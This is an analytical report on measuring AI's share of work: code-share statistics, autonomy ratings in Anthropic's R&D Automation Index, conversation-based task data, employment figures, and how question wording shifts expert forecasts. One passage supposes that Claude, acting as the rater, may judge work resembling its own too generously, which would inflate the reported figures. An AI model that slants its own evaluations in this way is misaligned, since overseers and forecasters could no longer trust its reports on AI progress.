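The data behind the 29% figure end in December 2024, two months before Claude Code launched. But the journal article, published in January 2026, describes the figure as current, and Nolan reported a week later that about 29% of American Python functions "are now AI-written". Comparing the 29% with Anthropic's 70–90% from January 2026 makes the gap between AI companies and everyone else look much larger than it may have been, because the two figures are more than a year apart.

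Daniotti cites similar claims by Microsoft and Amazon as a sign that the estimate holds beyond open-source Python. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, which is mildly reassuring. But Google's two figures, 28.7% and 70.6%, describe the same engineers in the same month, and only the first matches the estimate. Until companies say what they are counting, a match between their figures and an outside estimate could easily be luck.

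### Why the share doesn't give the productivity gain

AI's share of a company's code doesn't by itself show how much more engineers get done. A 90% share would mean a tenfold increase per engineer if people still wrote as much code as before and every line were worth the same, but either assumption may be false.

Let *m* be the amount of code per engineer compared with the old level, when people wrote nearly all of it, and let *s* be AI's share today. The amount that people write, again compared with the old level, is

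m × (1 − s)

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. If AI writes 80% of that code, people write 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much as they used to. If AI writes 90%, they write 0.8 times as much. This ten-point difference therefore determines whether Anthropic's engineers write more or less code by hand than they did before AI. They write the same amount if the AI share is 87.5%.

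| Code per engineer | Written by people if AI's share is 80% | Written by people if AI's share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old level | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 times | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The 1.6 figure is hard to believe. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and Cherny had stopped months before that. Much of the remaining 20% is probably automatically generated files and lines that Claude wrote but wasn't credited for, which suggests the share of hand-written code in May was well under 20%.

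The table also shows that the same share can go with very different amounts of code. A company where AI writes 80% of the code might be producing twice as much as before or eight times as much. The amount of code can also grow faster than the amount of useful work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double at a company where AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that hardly matters. If an engineer writes 100 lines, AI adds 900, and each AI line is worth a twentieth of a human one, then AI has written 90% of the code but the total value has risen by only 45%.

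A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that well-run companies review code before merging it, so the quality of merged code would have to fall a long way for the gain to be so small. But good code can still matter little, as in Greenblatt's example of a web page for viewing experiment results, which an engineer might now ask AI to build but would once have done without. Some of the extra work is valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

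Direct measures of productivity show much smaller gains than the amount of code does. Anthropic calls its own factor of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Its research staff reported a factor of 4, the median guess of 130 people comparing their output with what they would manage without any AI, and the company thinks that is somewhat too high as well. In January, when AI was helping with 70–90% of the code, Anthropic reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests a day.

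The GitHub study found the weakest link of all between AI's share of code and programmers' output. Going from no AI to a 29% share was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the individual changes that programmers save. Output would have risen by 41% if people had kept writing as much as before and AI had only added to it, so most of AI's code seems to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. The gain came entirely from senior programmers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. The study found no significant gain for beginners, even though they used AI more. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make these estimates too low. However, the estimated gain rose by half from the 2.4% in an earlier version of the paper, while the estimated AI share hardly changed.

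Tabachnyk and colleagues treat AI's share of code as only a "proxy" for productivity. The share can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is. It rose by 41% in relative terms when they changed the software to store and reuse suggestions, so that more of them appeared in time. To measure productivity, they studied a different feature, which edits code according to a short written instruction. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't. The users then submitted 17.5% more finished changes a month than expected from the comparison. Developers chose whether to use the feature, so some of that difference may come from other differences between the groups, although the two had followed similar trends beforehand.

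### The case for tracking it anyway

Greenblatt doesn't think the share of code is a good measure of automation, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up, but would still track some versions of it, such as the share of merged lines, because they have some predictive value and are easier to measure than the speed-up. That seems right, since estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from 1.04 to 4 times, depending on who is asked and how, while a company can compute its share of merged lines from its records every day by the same rules. Anthropic's share rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in 15 months, which was a real change in how its engineers work, even if the effect on their productivity is unclear.

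Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document, such as the system card released with each new model, and to explain exactly how the company measured it. The footnote in Anthropic's June report defines which code counts, but doesn't give the number of lines other software generated or how much of Claude's work the records miss. Greenblatt would also like company leaders to predict, for the next 3 to 12 months, which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up their engineers.

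A milestone for AI's share of all code would be a poor choice, because AI could reach it through volume alone. Programmers made about a billion commits on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 the site was on course for about 14 billion in a year. If AI accounted for all of that growth, its share of commits would be at least 93%, even with people making as many as before.

Within one company, the share of code written by AI is approaching 100%. Near that limit, the share written by people becomes the better guide, but gaps in the records can hide it. If a company's records miss 5% of the lines that AI writes, its published AI share will never pass 95%, even if AI writes all the code.

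## Measures of how much work AI does: tasks, autonomy levels and jobs

Writing code is only part of building software, and most jobs involve no code. Researchers estimate AI's share of work in general by rating how independently AI handles each task, sorting records of AI use by task, or looking for AI's effects in employment statistics. The results differ widely. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude leads 26% of the company's own AI research and development. In nearly half of conversations in the Claude app, users hand a task over to AI more or less completely. US unemployment data show little sign of an effect from AI.

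### Rating AI's autonomy

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by the research organization Epoch AI, listed more than sixty tasks that go into making an AI model and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Epoch AI wrote its own list because the tasks in O\*NET are too broad. One of them, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

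At level 0 AI adds nothing, at level 1 it is occasionally useful, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task while a person does most of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic applied the same kind of scale to its own work and called the result the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index, along with figures on how the company oversees AI agents and divides up its computing power. The table combines Epoch's wording with Anthropic's results for August.

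| Level | What AI does | Work at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close human direction | over 90% |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | 0% |

A question about when AI will do half of Anthropic's research could therefore have resolved already, be close to resolving, or be years away, depending on which level counts as doing the work. If the remaining work is all at level 2, the average rating is about 3.2 out of 5, which a careless reader could misread as "63% automated".

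In February Claude led less than 1% of the work. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months means the odds doubled about every five weeks. At that pace Claude would have led half of the work by October and would lead 90% by around February 2027. But a rating in whole numbers can make steady progress look sudden. If AI did 75% of the steps in most tasks in February and 85% in August, and the rater put the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at 80%, the share of tasks that AI leads would jump from almost nothing to more than half, although AI's share of the steps rose by only 10 percentage points. The next line, between "leads" and "autonomous", may be much harder to cross, because people have to stop checking the work.

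The index also depends on which work Anthropic samples and how much each piece counts. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) gives the 26% as a share of "measured work" and the 90% as a share of tasks, but shares of work and shares of tasks can be very different. For example, a researcher's week might once have consisted of eight one-hour tasks and two 16-hour tasks. AI now leads six of the short ones, and the researcher spends six minutes supervising each.

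| How the tasks are weighted | Calculation | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| By the hours they used to take | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| By the hours the researcher now spends | 0.6 ÷ 34.6 | 2% |

Under the last weighting, AI's tasks count for less as it does them faster, so AI could take over more of the work while its measured share hardly changed.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

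Claude does most of the rating. This is practical because no person could read thousands of work records every few months, and a model can apply the same written scale to all of them. Human ratings would also involve judgment; Epoch's researchers, for example, call their own ratings "quite subjective".

Still, Claude may be too generous to work that resembles its own. A judge that reads only written records would also miss decisions that researchers made in conversation, so it might credit Claude with leading a project when it was following their plan. Anthropic has reasons to like a high figure, because it sells Claude and because a fast-rising figure supports its chief executive's case for slowing the industry down. It also has a reason to dislike one, since a high figure could bring regulation. The 26% figure is therefore a weak basis for settling a forecasting question by itself, though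 none of this shows that it is too high.

A change of judge could cause a break in the series, as a new question did in the Census Bureau's survey. If a newer Claude model is more likely to rate the same work as "leading", the share will rise even if nothing changes in the laboratory. Rating February's work again with August's judge would show the size of the effect.

Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the announcement, that outside verification would require a method shared across companies and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another company's model would not share Claude's possible bias toward itself, but it would also lack any record of conversations held over lunch. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data so they can monitor the index themselves.

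METR has already had some of this access. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

This gives a rough way to check the index. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If people's time is the only limit, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the work AI does, so a speed-up of 1.8 corresponds to a share of 44%. Counting only the work Claude leads gives a speed-up of 1.35, and counting everything at "collaborates" or above gives at least 10. METR's figure falls between the two, which is consistent with AI saving some of the time, but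 far from all of it, on tasks where it collaborates.

The check is rough because both computing power and people's time limit research, and because METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks. Those values correspond to AI doing 7% to 60% of the work. Outsiders also have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

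A company and an outsider can disagree about whether AI has passed a threshold, even when they have the same data. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Forecasters who write a question about such a threshold need to specify whose judgment counts.

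### Good work, new work and missing tasks

An autonomy rating describes AI's role in a task, not the quality of the result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) measured quality in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the jobs at Epoch. A model could get about that score by meeting two-thirds of the requirements on every task, and a person may then have to fix every piece of work. It could also get that score by doing two-thirds of the tasks perfectly, which would leave a person only the rest to deal with.

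*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, because a person still supervises and approves its work. METR likewise found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, a website that summarized the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

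AI also changes what people work on, which makes its share of the work hard to define. A commenter on a Redwood Research post considers "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for this reason. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work it helped with would not otherwise have been done. If both figures measure work in the same way, about 16% of all their work was new, and Claude was involved in 52% of the rest. Claude's involvement would therefore exceed a 55% threshold only if the new work were counted.

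The choice of task list can change the result further. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, or about 13 per occupation. Suppose O*NET lists 20 tasks for a job and AI can help with 10 of them, or 50%. If interviews add 13 tasks and AI can help with only three of those, the share falls to 39%, even though neither the AI nor the job has changed.

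Tasks can also disappear. Epoch's researchers give the example of writing a memo to summarize results, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share information in other ways. A fixed list of tasks would count the memo as work that AI hasn't automated, even though nobody needs to write it any more.

### Sorting conversations by task

An AI company can also look at what its customers ask for. Anthropic's Economic Index reports sort samples of Claude conversations by work task and by how people use the AI. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took transcripts from November 2025, removed identifying details and had Claude answer questions about them, such as how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

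The reports distinguish automation from augmentation. In automation, as The Decoder explains, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, learns something from it or asks for its feedback. These categories describe the conversation, so they can misrepresent how much of the work Claude did. If someone asks for a draft in a single message and then spends two hours rewriting it in another program, the conversation looks like automation. A conversation in which the user asks for ten small changes and then sends off the result looks like augmentation, even though Claude wrote every word.

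HR Dive reported that the split in an early edition was 57% augmentation to 43% automation. Augmentation's share then fell, but recovered to just over half of conversations in the Claude app by November 2025. When businesses connect their own software to Claude through its application programming interface (API), most use involves automation. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September 2025 that the share was 77%.

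The overall figure therefore depends on how much traffic comes through each channel. If 45% of app conversations and 77% of API requests are automated, the overall rate is 51% when the API carries a fifth of the traffic and 61% when it carries half. That shift in traffic would raise the rate by about ten points even if no customer delegated more than before.

Journalists have drawn opposite conclusions from these reports. Claims Journal read the 77% figure as adding to the risk that AI would "upend livelihoods". Four months later, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. The two articles stressed different channels, and neither could show whether anyone had lost a job, because people whom a company has replaced with AI don't appear in its Claude logs.

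A share of conversations also differs from a share of labor, because the logs leave out the work that people do without AI. Suppose an office does 1,000 hours of work in a week and has 200 conversations with Claude. In 80 of them, or 40%, someone hands over a task that would have taken half an hour. AI has then taken over 40 hours of work, or 4% of the total. If the staff also have 200 chats about recipes and holidays, the automated share of conversations falls to 20%, but AI still does 4% of the work.

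Anthropic has tried to relate conversations with Claude to labor through a measure called "observed exposure", the source of the 33% figure for computer and mathematical occupations. The researchers record which of an occupation's tasks appear in Claude's work-related traffic and weight each task by the share of working time it takes up. To combine occupations into a group, they weight each occupation by the number of people it employs. The result shows how much of a job consists of tasks that people bring to Claude, not how much of the job Claude does.

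The first step, matching a conversation to a task, is also unreliable. Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers with task measures based on conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four measures was below 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data but only 22% in the survey, largely because the software that sorts chats puts too many of them in general categories such as editing.

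Results also depend on how finely researchers divide up the tasks. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 tasks in its January report, and the top ten accounted for 24% of conversations. Bick and colleagues use O*NET's broader work activities, each of which can cover several of those tasks. Whether a milestone such as "ten tasks account for half of AI use" has been met could therefore depend on which list is used.

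An AI's classification of logs is more convincing when other evidence can confirm it. In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model classify each session and then compared the results with automatic records, such as whether anyone had added or deleted lines of code. About 56% of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, and 14% were for planning or exploring. People made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Whether Claude did most of the work depends on how much the planning is worth, which can't be determined from automatic records.

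### Jobs as a milestone

Forecasters can avoid classifying tasks by asking about employment. Governments publish employment figures regularly, AI companies don't control them, and people care about employment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of people on payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But everything else in the economy affects these figures too, not just AI.

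An ordinary recession could push US unemployment past 8% by 2030, so a question that uses that threshold to test whether AI is replacing workers could resolve yes for another reason. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020, and AI caused neither rise. If the question writer adds "because of AI", somebody has to decide the cause, and the official figure is no longer enough to settle the question.

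The milestone can also be missed even when AI is replacing many workers, because the unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for one. In a labor force of 100 people with four unemployed, the rate is 4%. If AI displaces five workers and they all look for work, the rate rises to 9%. If all five give up looking, it becomes 4 ÷ 95, or 4.2%. The participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall in the second case but not in the first. It also falls when more people retire or go to college, so it must be adjusted for age before it is very useful for measuring AI's effect.

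Heavy use of AI does not necessarily reduce employment. If AI does half the work on each insurance claim, and cheaper claims handling lets the insurer take on twice as many customers, the insurer needs as many people as before. Displaced workers may also find other jobs.

Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI rely on employers to report the cause accurately. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and one that fears bad publicity may not mention it. The counts also miss firms that shrink by not hiring. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and AI takes over their work, the firm will be 27% smaller after three years without having laid anyone off.

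A better test compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, since a recession affects both. Anthropic made this comparison and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The Decoder describes the possible slowdown in hiring young people as the first warning sign. But the comparison depends on measuring exposure accurately, and Bick and colleagues think that measures based on chat logs, including the one Anthropic used, are probably inaccurate. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by two percentage points in exposed occupations and not at all in others. If a quarter of the workers in each group belong in the other, researchers will measure rises of 1.5 and 0.5 points, a gap of one point instead of two.

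Robots show how long such effects can take. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further behind in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Robots can now do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The 34% would therefore be far too high as a forecast of job losses for decades. Software is much cheaper to copy than a robot, so AI that works on a computer may well spread faster.

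Employment statistics are also slow. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that British and American figures showed little sign of AI. But one expert it quoted pointed out that the figures were some months old and that much of the progress in AI had come since then. A question that closes in December 2027 may therefore have to be settled with figures from the autumn, so its writer should say which month counts. If the question compares occupations, the writer should also list in advance those exposed to AI, so that a judge can't choose them after seeing which jobs have disappeared.

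## Experiments on question wording: the same future, different dates

In October 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do all human work by either 2047 or 2116, depending on the version of the question. Each researcher received a version at random, so the 69-year difference probably comes from the questions rather than the people answering them.

### Every task or every occupation

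AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey and describes it in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached.

One version, which 1,714 people answered, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other version, with 774 answers, was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions in both were to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts had also asked both questions in 2016 and 2022, and *Thousands of AI Authors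 on the Future of AI* gives the results of all three surveys.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates are in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up an accountant's job, or a surgeon's. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, and for any year

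P(FAOL by that year) ≥ P(HLMI by that year)

FAOL could even come first, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. Yet in all three surveys, the researchers expected it decades later.

In 2023, asking about occupations rather than HLMI made the forecast wait three to four times as long. The wait for a 10% chance rose from 4 years to 14, and the wait for a 50% chance rose from 24 years to 93. By comparison, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

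The 2116 date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. A minority of doubters can make that year much later. If 40% of respondents thought full automation would practically never happen, the average would reach 50% only once the other 60% gave it an average probability of 83%. Some people did answer "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years.

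### Why the dates differ

The researchers say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. The simplest is that people think of an occupation as more than a set of tasks. A surgeon, for example, also has to decide which task comes next and notice when something is going wrong. Since deciding and noticing are themselves tasks, and the HLMI question covers every task, this explains the gap only if respondents read "task" narrowly.

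Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse. That could explain some of the gap, but explaining all of it would take a lot of pessimism. If respondents thought full automation by 2116 was 90% likely without a disruption, they would need to see a 44% chance of a disruption that delays it past 2116 to bring their estimate down to 50%.

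The occupation question also came after several others. Respondents first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just said that machines won't be able to replace therapists until 2090 can't consistently put full automation in 2050, but someone answering the HLMI question may never have thought about therapists.

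Another part of the survey suggests that specific prompts can push answers in an illogical direction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Other respondents, asked about the chance that a failure to control advanced AI would cause this, gave a median of 10%, although such a failure is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

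In test interviews, some people seemed to think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The answers about which occupation would be automated last offer little support for this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, and none of the top five consists mainly of manual labor.

Finally, respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers hurrying through a survey would have less time to check the definition than specialists writing a review, so they could plausibly misread it too.

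The earlier questions about jobs and the confusion with adoption look like the best explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. It changed the instructions and the preceding questions as well as swapping "tasks" for "occupations", though people often describe it as a test of the swap alone.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also randomly varied the form of the question. It asked some respondents when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability form), and others for the chance of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-year form).

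The fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the fixed-year group's after 34. At 20 years, the first group therefore considered HLMI more likely than not, while the second did not. The published date of 2047 gives the two question forms equal weight. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

The survey doesn't show why this happens, but each form of the question may hint at an answer. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will, while asking for the chance 40 years from now suggests that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait.

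The form of the question made more difference than where respondents had studied. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, while the two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart. If one survey asked only for years and the next only for probabilities, the forecast date could be 17 years later in the second survey even if no one had changed their mind.

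Surveys that keep the same wording can still pick up a change of opinion. In 2023, even the question form that produced longer waits gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. The change was also similar under both definitions, with the waits for HLMI and FAOL each falling by about 35%. Likewise, the old and new wordings of the Census Bureau's survey of firms gave different levels but similar growth. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so the shift in its date may be noise.

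The late forecast for FAOL also depends on how the researchers fitted their curves. Half of the sample answered the fixed-year version, which asked about occupations no more than 50 years ahead, but the combined forecast reached 50% only after 93 years. The researchers therefore had to extend the curves for that half more than 40 years beyond the last answer.

The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a third way to get a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that covered 20% of the distance in 5 years would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer than to the FAOL one. But each answer was about only one area of AI, and the slowest area would determine when machines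 can do everything.

### The dates since 2023

These dates record opinion in October 2023 and are not current forecasts. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the survey as the most recent large poll of experts, but reported that prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. On Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

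Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't yet shown whose HLMI dates are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a later survey that also asked about HLMI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest effect of this kind comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs LEAP. The study's main part, described in FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), was a 2022 tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risk of various catastrophes.

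The researchers also surveyed college graduates, asking about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second. The disagreement in the tournament about extinction from AI attracted a lot of attention but was far smaller. The median AI expert put the risk at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

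The test changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested comparing two groups to separate the effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing tiny percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing everyday odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss. If the first group gave lower answers, the examples would matter more than the format.

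An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but thought it was probably smaller in the tournament because the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If it lowered estimates only a thousandfold, it would still turn 1% into 1 in 100,000.

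Yarrow cited the result while criticizing the wording of a LEAP question about scenarios. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that the criticism confused two problems. In Murphy's view, which isn't an official FRI position, the result shows how hard it is to elicit very small probabilities, while framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. Murphy agreed that framing matters and said LEAP would include tests of it.

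Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number available. That problem doesn't arise for a forecast such as a 40% chance that half of US firms will use AI by 2028, so the extinction result has little bearing on most adoption forecasts. It is more relevant to remote possibilities, such as AI use among firms falling below 5% by 2030. But AI Impacts' experiments concern ordinary probabilities and distant dates, so Murphy's reply doesn't rule out wording effects in general.

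*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers see the larger number and conclude that 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. A survey can avoid this by asking everyone for a number of chances in a million.

### Testing a question before using it

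Yarrow argues that researchers can't tell how much a question's wording affects the answers if they use only one version. They can measure the effect by splitting the sample and giving each group a different version. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, did this by giving respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities.

A small panel will detect only large effects. Suppose 200 experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If 100 experts see each version of the question, chance alone could make the two averages differ by seven points. A question writer with a small panel should therefore separately test the one or two changes most likely to matter. For instance, to explain the gap between tasks and occupations, AI Impacts could ask about occupations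 with and without the earlier questions on particular jobs.

Some wording changes have no detectable effect. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research. The example made no significant difference, so the researchers could combine the two groups' answers.

An interviewer can also ask the same person for both a year and a probability. If someone gives 2035 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, but later puts the chance by 2035 at 20%, the interviewer can ask which answer they meant. AI Impacts gave each person only one form of the question to avoid confusion, so it couldn't catch contradictions like this one. It did catch a simpler contradiction in the answers of 196 people, or 7% of the sample, who gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later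 date than by an earlier one.

Survey designers can test whether respondents understand a question by including an invented case. For FAOL, the case might be a machine that does all of an accountant's work better and more cheaply than the accountant, but that no firm has bought. Anyone who says that accounting isn't yet fully automatable is thinking about adoption rather than feasibility. AI Impacts tried out its new questions in interviews, but a case like this in the survey itself would show how many respondents had misunderstood, and whether they gave later dates than the others.

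The results of every version should then appear next to the headline figure. Averaging 2047 and 2116 gives a date around 2081, which neither group forecast. Publishing the individual answers helps too, because others can try different ways of combining them. AI Impacts has released its anonymized data, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that anyone can use to run their own.

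## Expert forecasts of adoption levels and how they have scored

Experts on the LEAP panel expect generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by the end of 2030. FRI, which runs the panel, has described this forecast as both nine times and about four times the current level, because it measured from different starting points.

### The panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, and they put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The members of the public are mostly people who were unusually active in earlier studies,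 so they may think harder about the questions than most Americans would, even though FRI weights their answers to match the population.

The mix of experts seems to have little effect on the forecasts. FRI compared the four professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance. Experts and superforecasters usually agree too, but they differ on self-driving taxis. The median expert expects these to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8%.

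### The work-hours question

In the second half of 2025, the panel forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The answer will come from a future edition of the St. Louis Fed study, using the midpoint if it gives a range. If that study is unavailable, the answer will come from a similar study or the panel's own estimate. Panelists were therefore predicting a published estimate, not the true percentage.

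The researchers now publish the figure every quarter, but these rules don't specify which quarter's figure settles a forecast for December 31, or whether a later revision counts. Under the question's wording, an expert panel that FRI appoints chooses a substitute study, while under the detailed rules FRI chooses it.

A substitute study could change the answer even if it measured the same behavior. The midpoint of the survey's range tends to be too high, by about a fifth in the researchers' example of a single worker. If that ratio held for the whole workforce, a study that recorded exact minutes would report about 15% instead of the current study's 18%.

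| Experts' forecasts of assisted work hours | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 25% quantile | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| Median 50% quantile | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Median 75% quantile | 6% | 14% | 28.4% |
| Middle half of experts' 50% quantiles | 3–5.1% | 5–15% | 9–30% |

The 9% for 2030 appears twice in the table with different meanings. In the first row, it reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, with one chance in four that the share would end below 9%. In the last row, it reflects disagreement among the experts, a quarter of whom gave a median forecast of 9% or lower. Murphy and colleagues estimate that, across all the questions that collected quantiles, individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation. The spread of the experts' median forecasts alone therefore understates the panel's uncertainty.

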